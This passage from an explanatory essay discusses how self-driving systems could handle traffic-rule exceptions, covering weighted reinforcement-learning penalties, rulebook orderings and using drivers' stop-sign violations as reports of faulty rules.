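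Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, used weights to handle the same German exception. Their program learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator and normally loses points for leaving its lane. Near an obstacle, the weight of that penalty drops from 1 to 0.1, while the weight for a collision stays at 1. They built 1,000 scenarios with a blocked lane and report high completion rates. But the program received the obstacles' locations from the simulator. A real car that mistook a shadow for an obstacle would wrongly reduce the penalty for crossing the line. And because the program adds rewards and penalties together, a large enough gain elsewhere could in principle outweigh a collision, which a rulebook that ranked avoiding collisions first would not allow.

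Some exceptions depend on what the vehicle is being used for. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rule order for an ambulance on duty could put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. A regulator could approve a short list of such alternative orders, each with the condition that activates it, and a court could check afterward whether the condition was met.

### Violations as reports of bad rules

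A car can learn from drivers without copying them if it stops at a widely ignored stop sign and also reports it. A sign stands out if 80 of 100 drivers roll through it but only 20 of 100 roll through similar signs nearby. The report should lead to a review, not an automatic change, because an authority that always changed signs to match what drivers do would repeat what happened with speed limits based on the 85th-percentile speed.

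Reviewers would first have to work out whether the fault lay in the order or in one of the rules. The annotators who wanted a car to hold its course when pedestrians walked close to it disagreed with the ScenicRules order, so the refitting program ranked predictability above keeping a safe distance in that scenario. Chang and colleagues suspect that the distance rule was at fault, because it penalized the car even though the pedestrians had closed the gap. Rewriting the rule to penalize the car only when it closes the gap itself would fix the problem without changing the order. A program that can only change the order will do so even when the fault is in a rule.

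Xiao and colleagues offer a way to sort the reports. They compare a recorded drive with other possible trajectories, and the drive fails if one of them would have violated the rule hierarchy less. The same test could apply to human drivers. If drivers keep crossing a solid line where a delivery van parks every morning, and no other trajectory would have violated the hierarchy less, the lane rule probably needs an exception or the street needs a loading bay.

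Drivers who roll through an empty stop sign would all fail that test, because they could have stopped. Whether the sign is pointless depends on what stopping reveals, which a car that always stops can record. After each stop, it could note whether its sensors had detected anyone they missed when it would have been too late for a rolling car to stop. If they detected no one new in 1,000 stops, the true rate would probably be below 0.3 percent. At a sign that 2,000 cars pass each day, this could still mean up to six hidden road users a day, so the authority would need more records before it replaced the sign.
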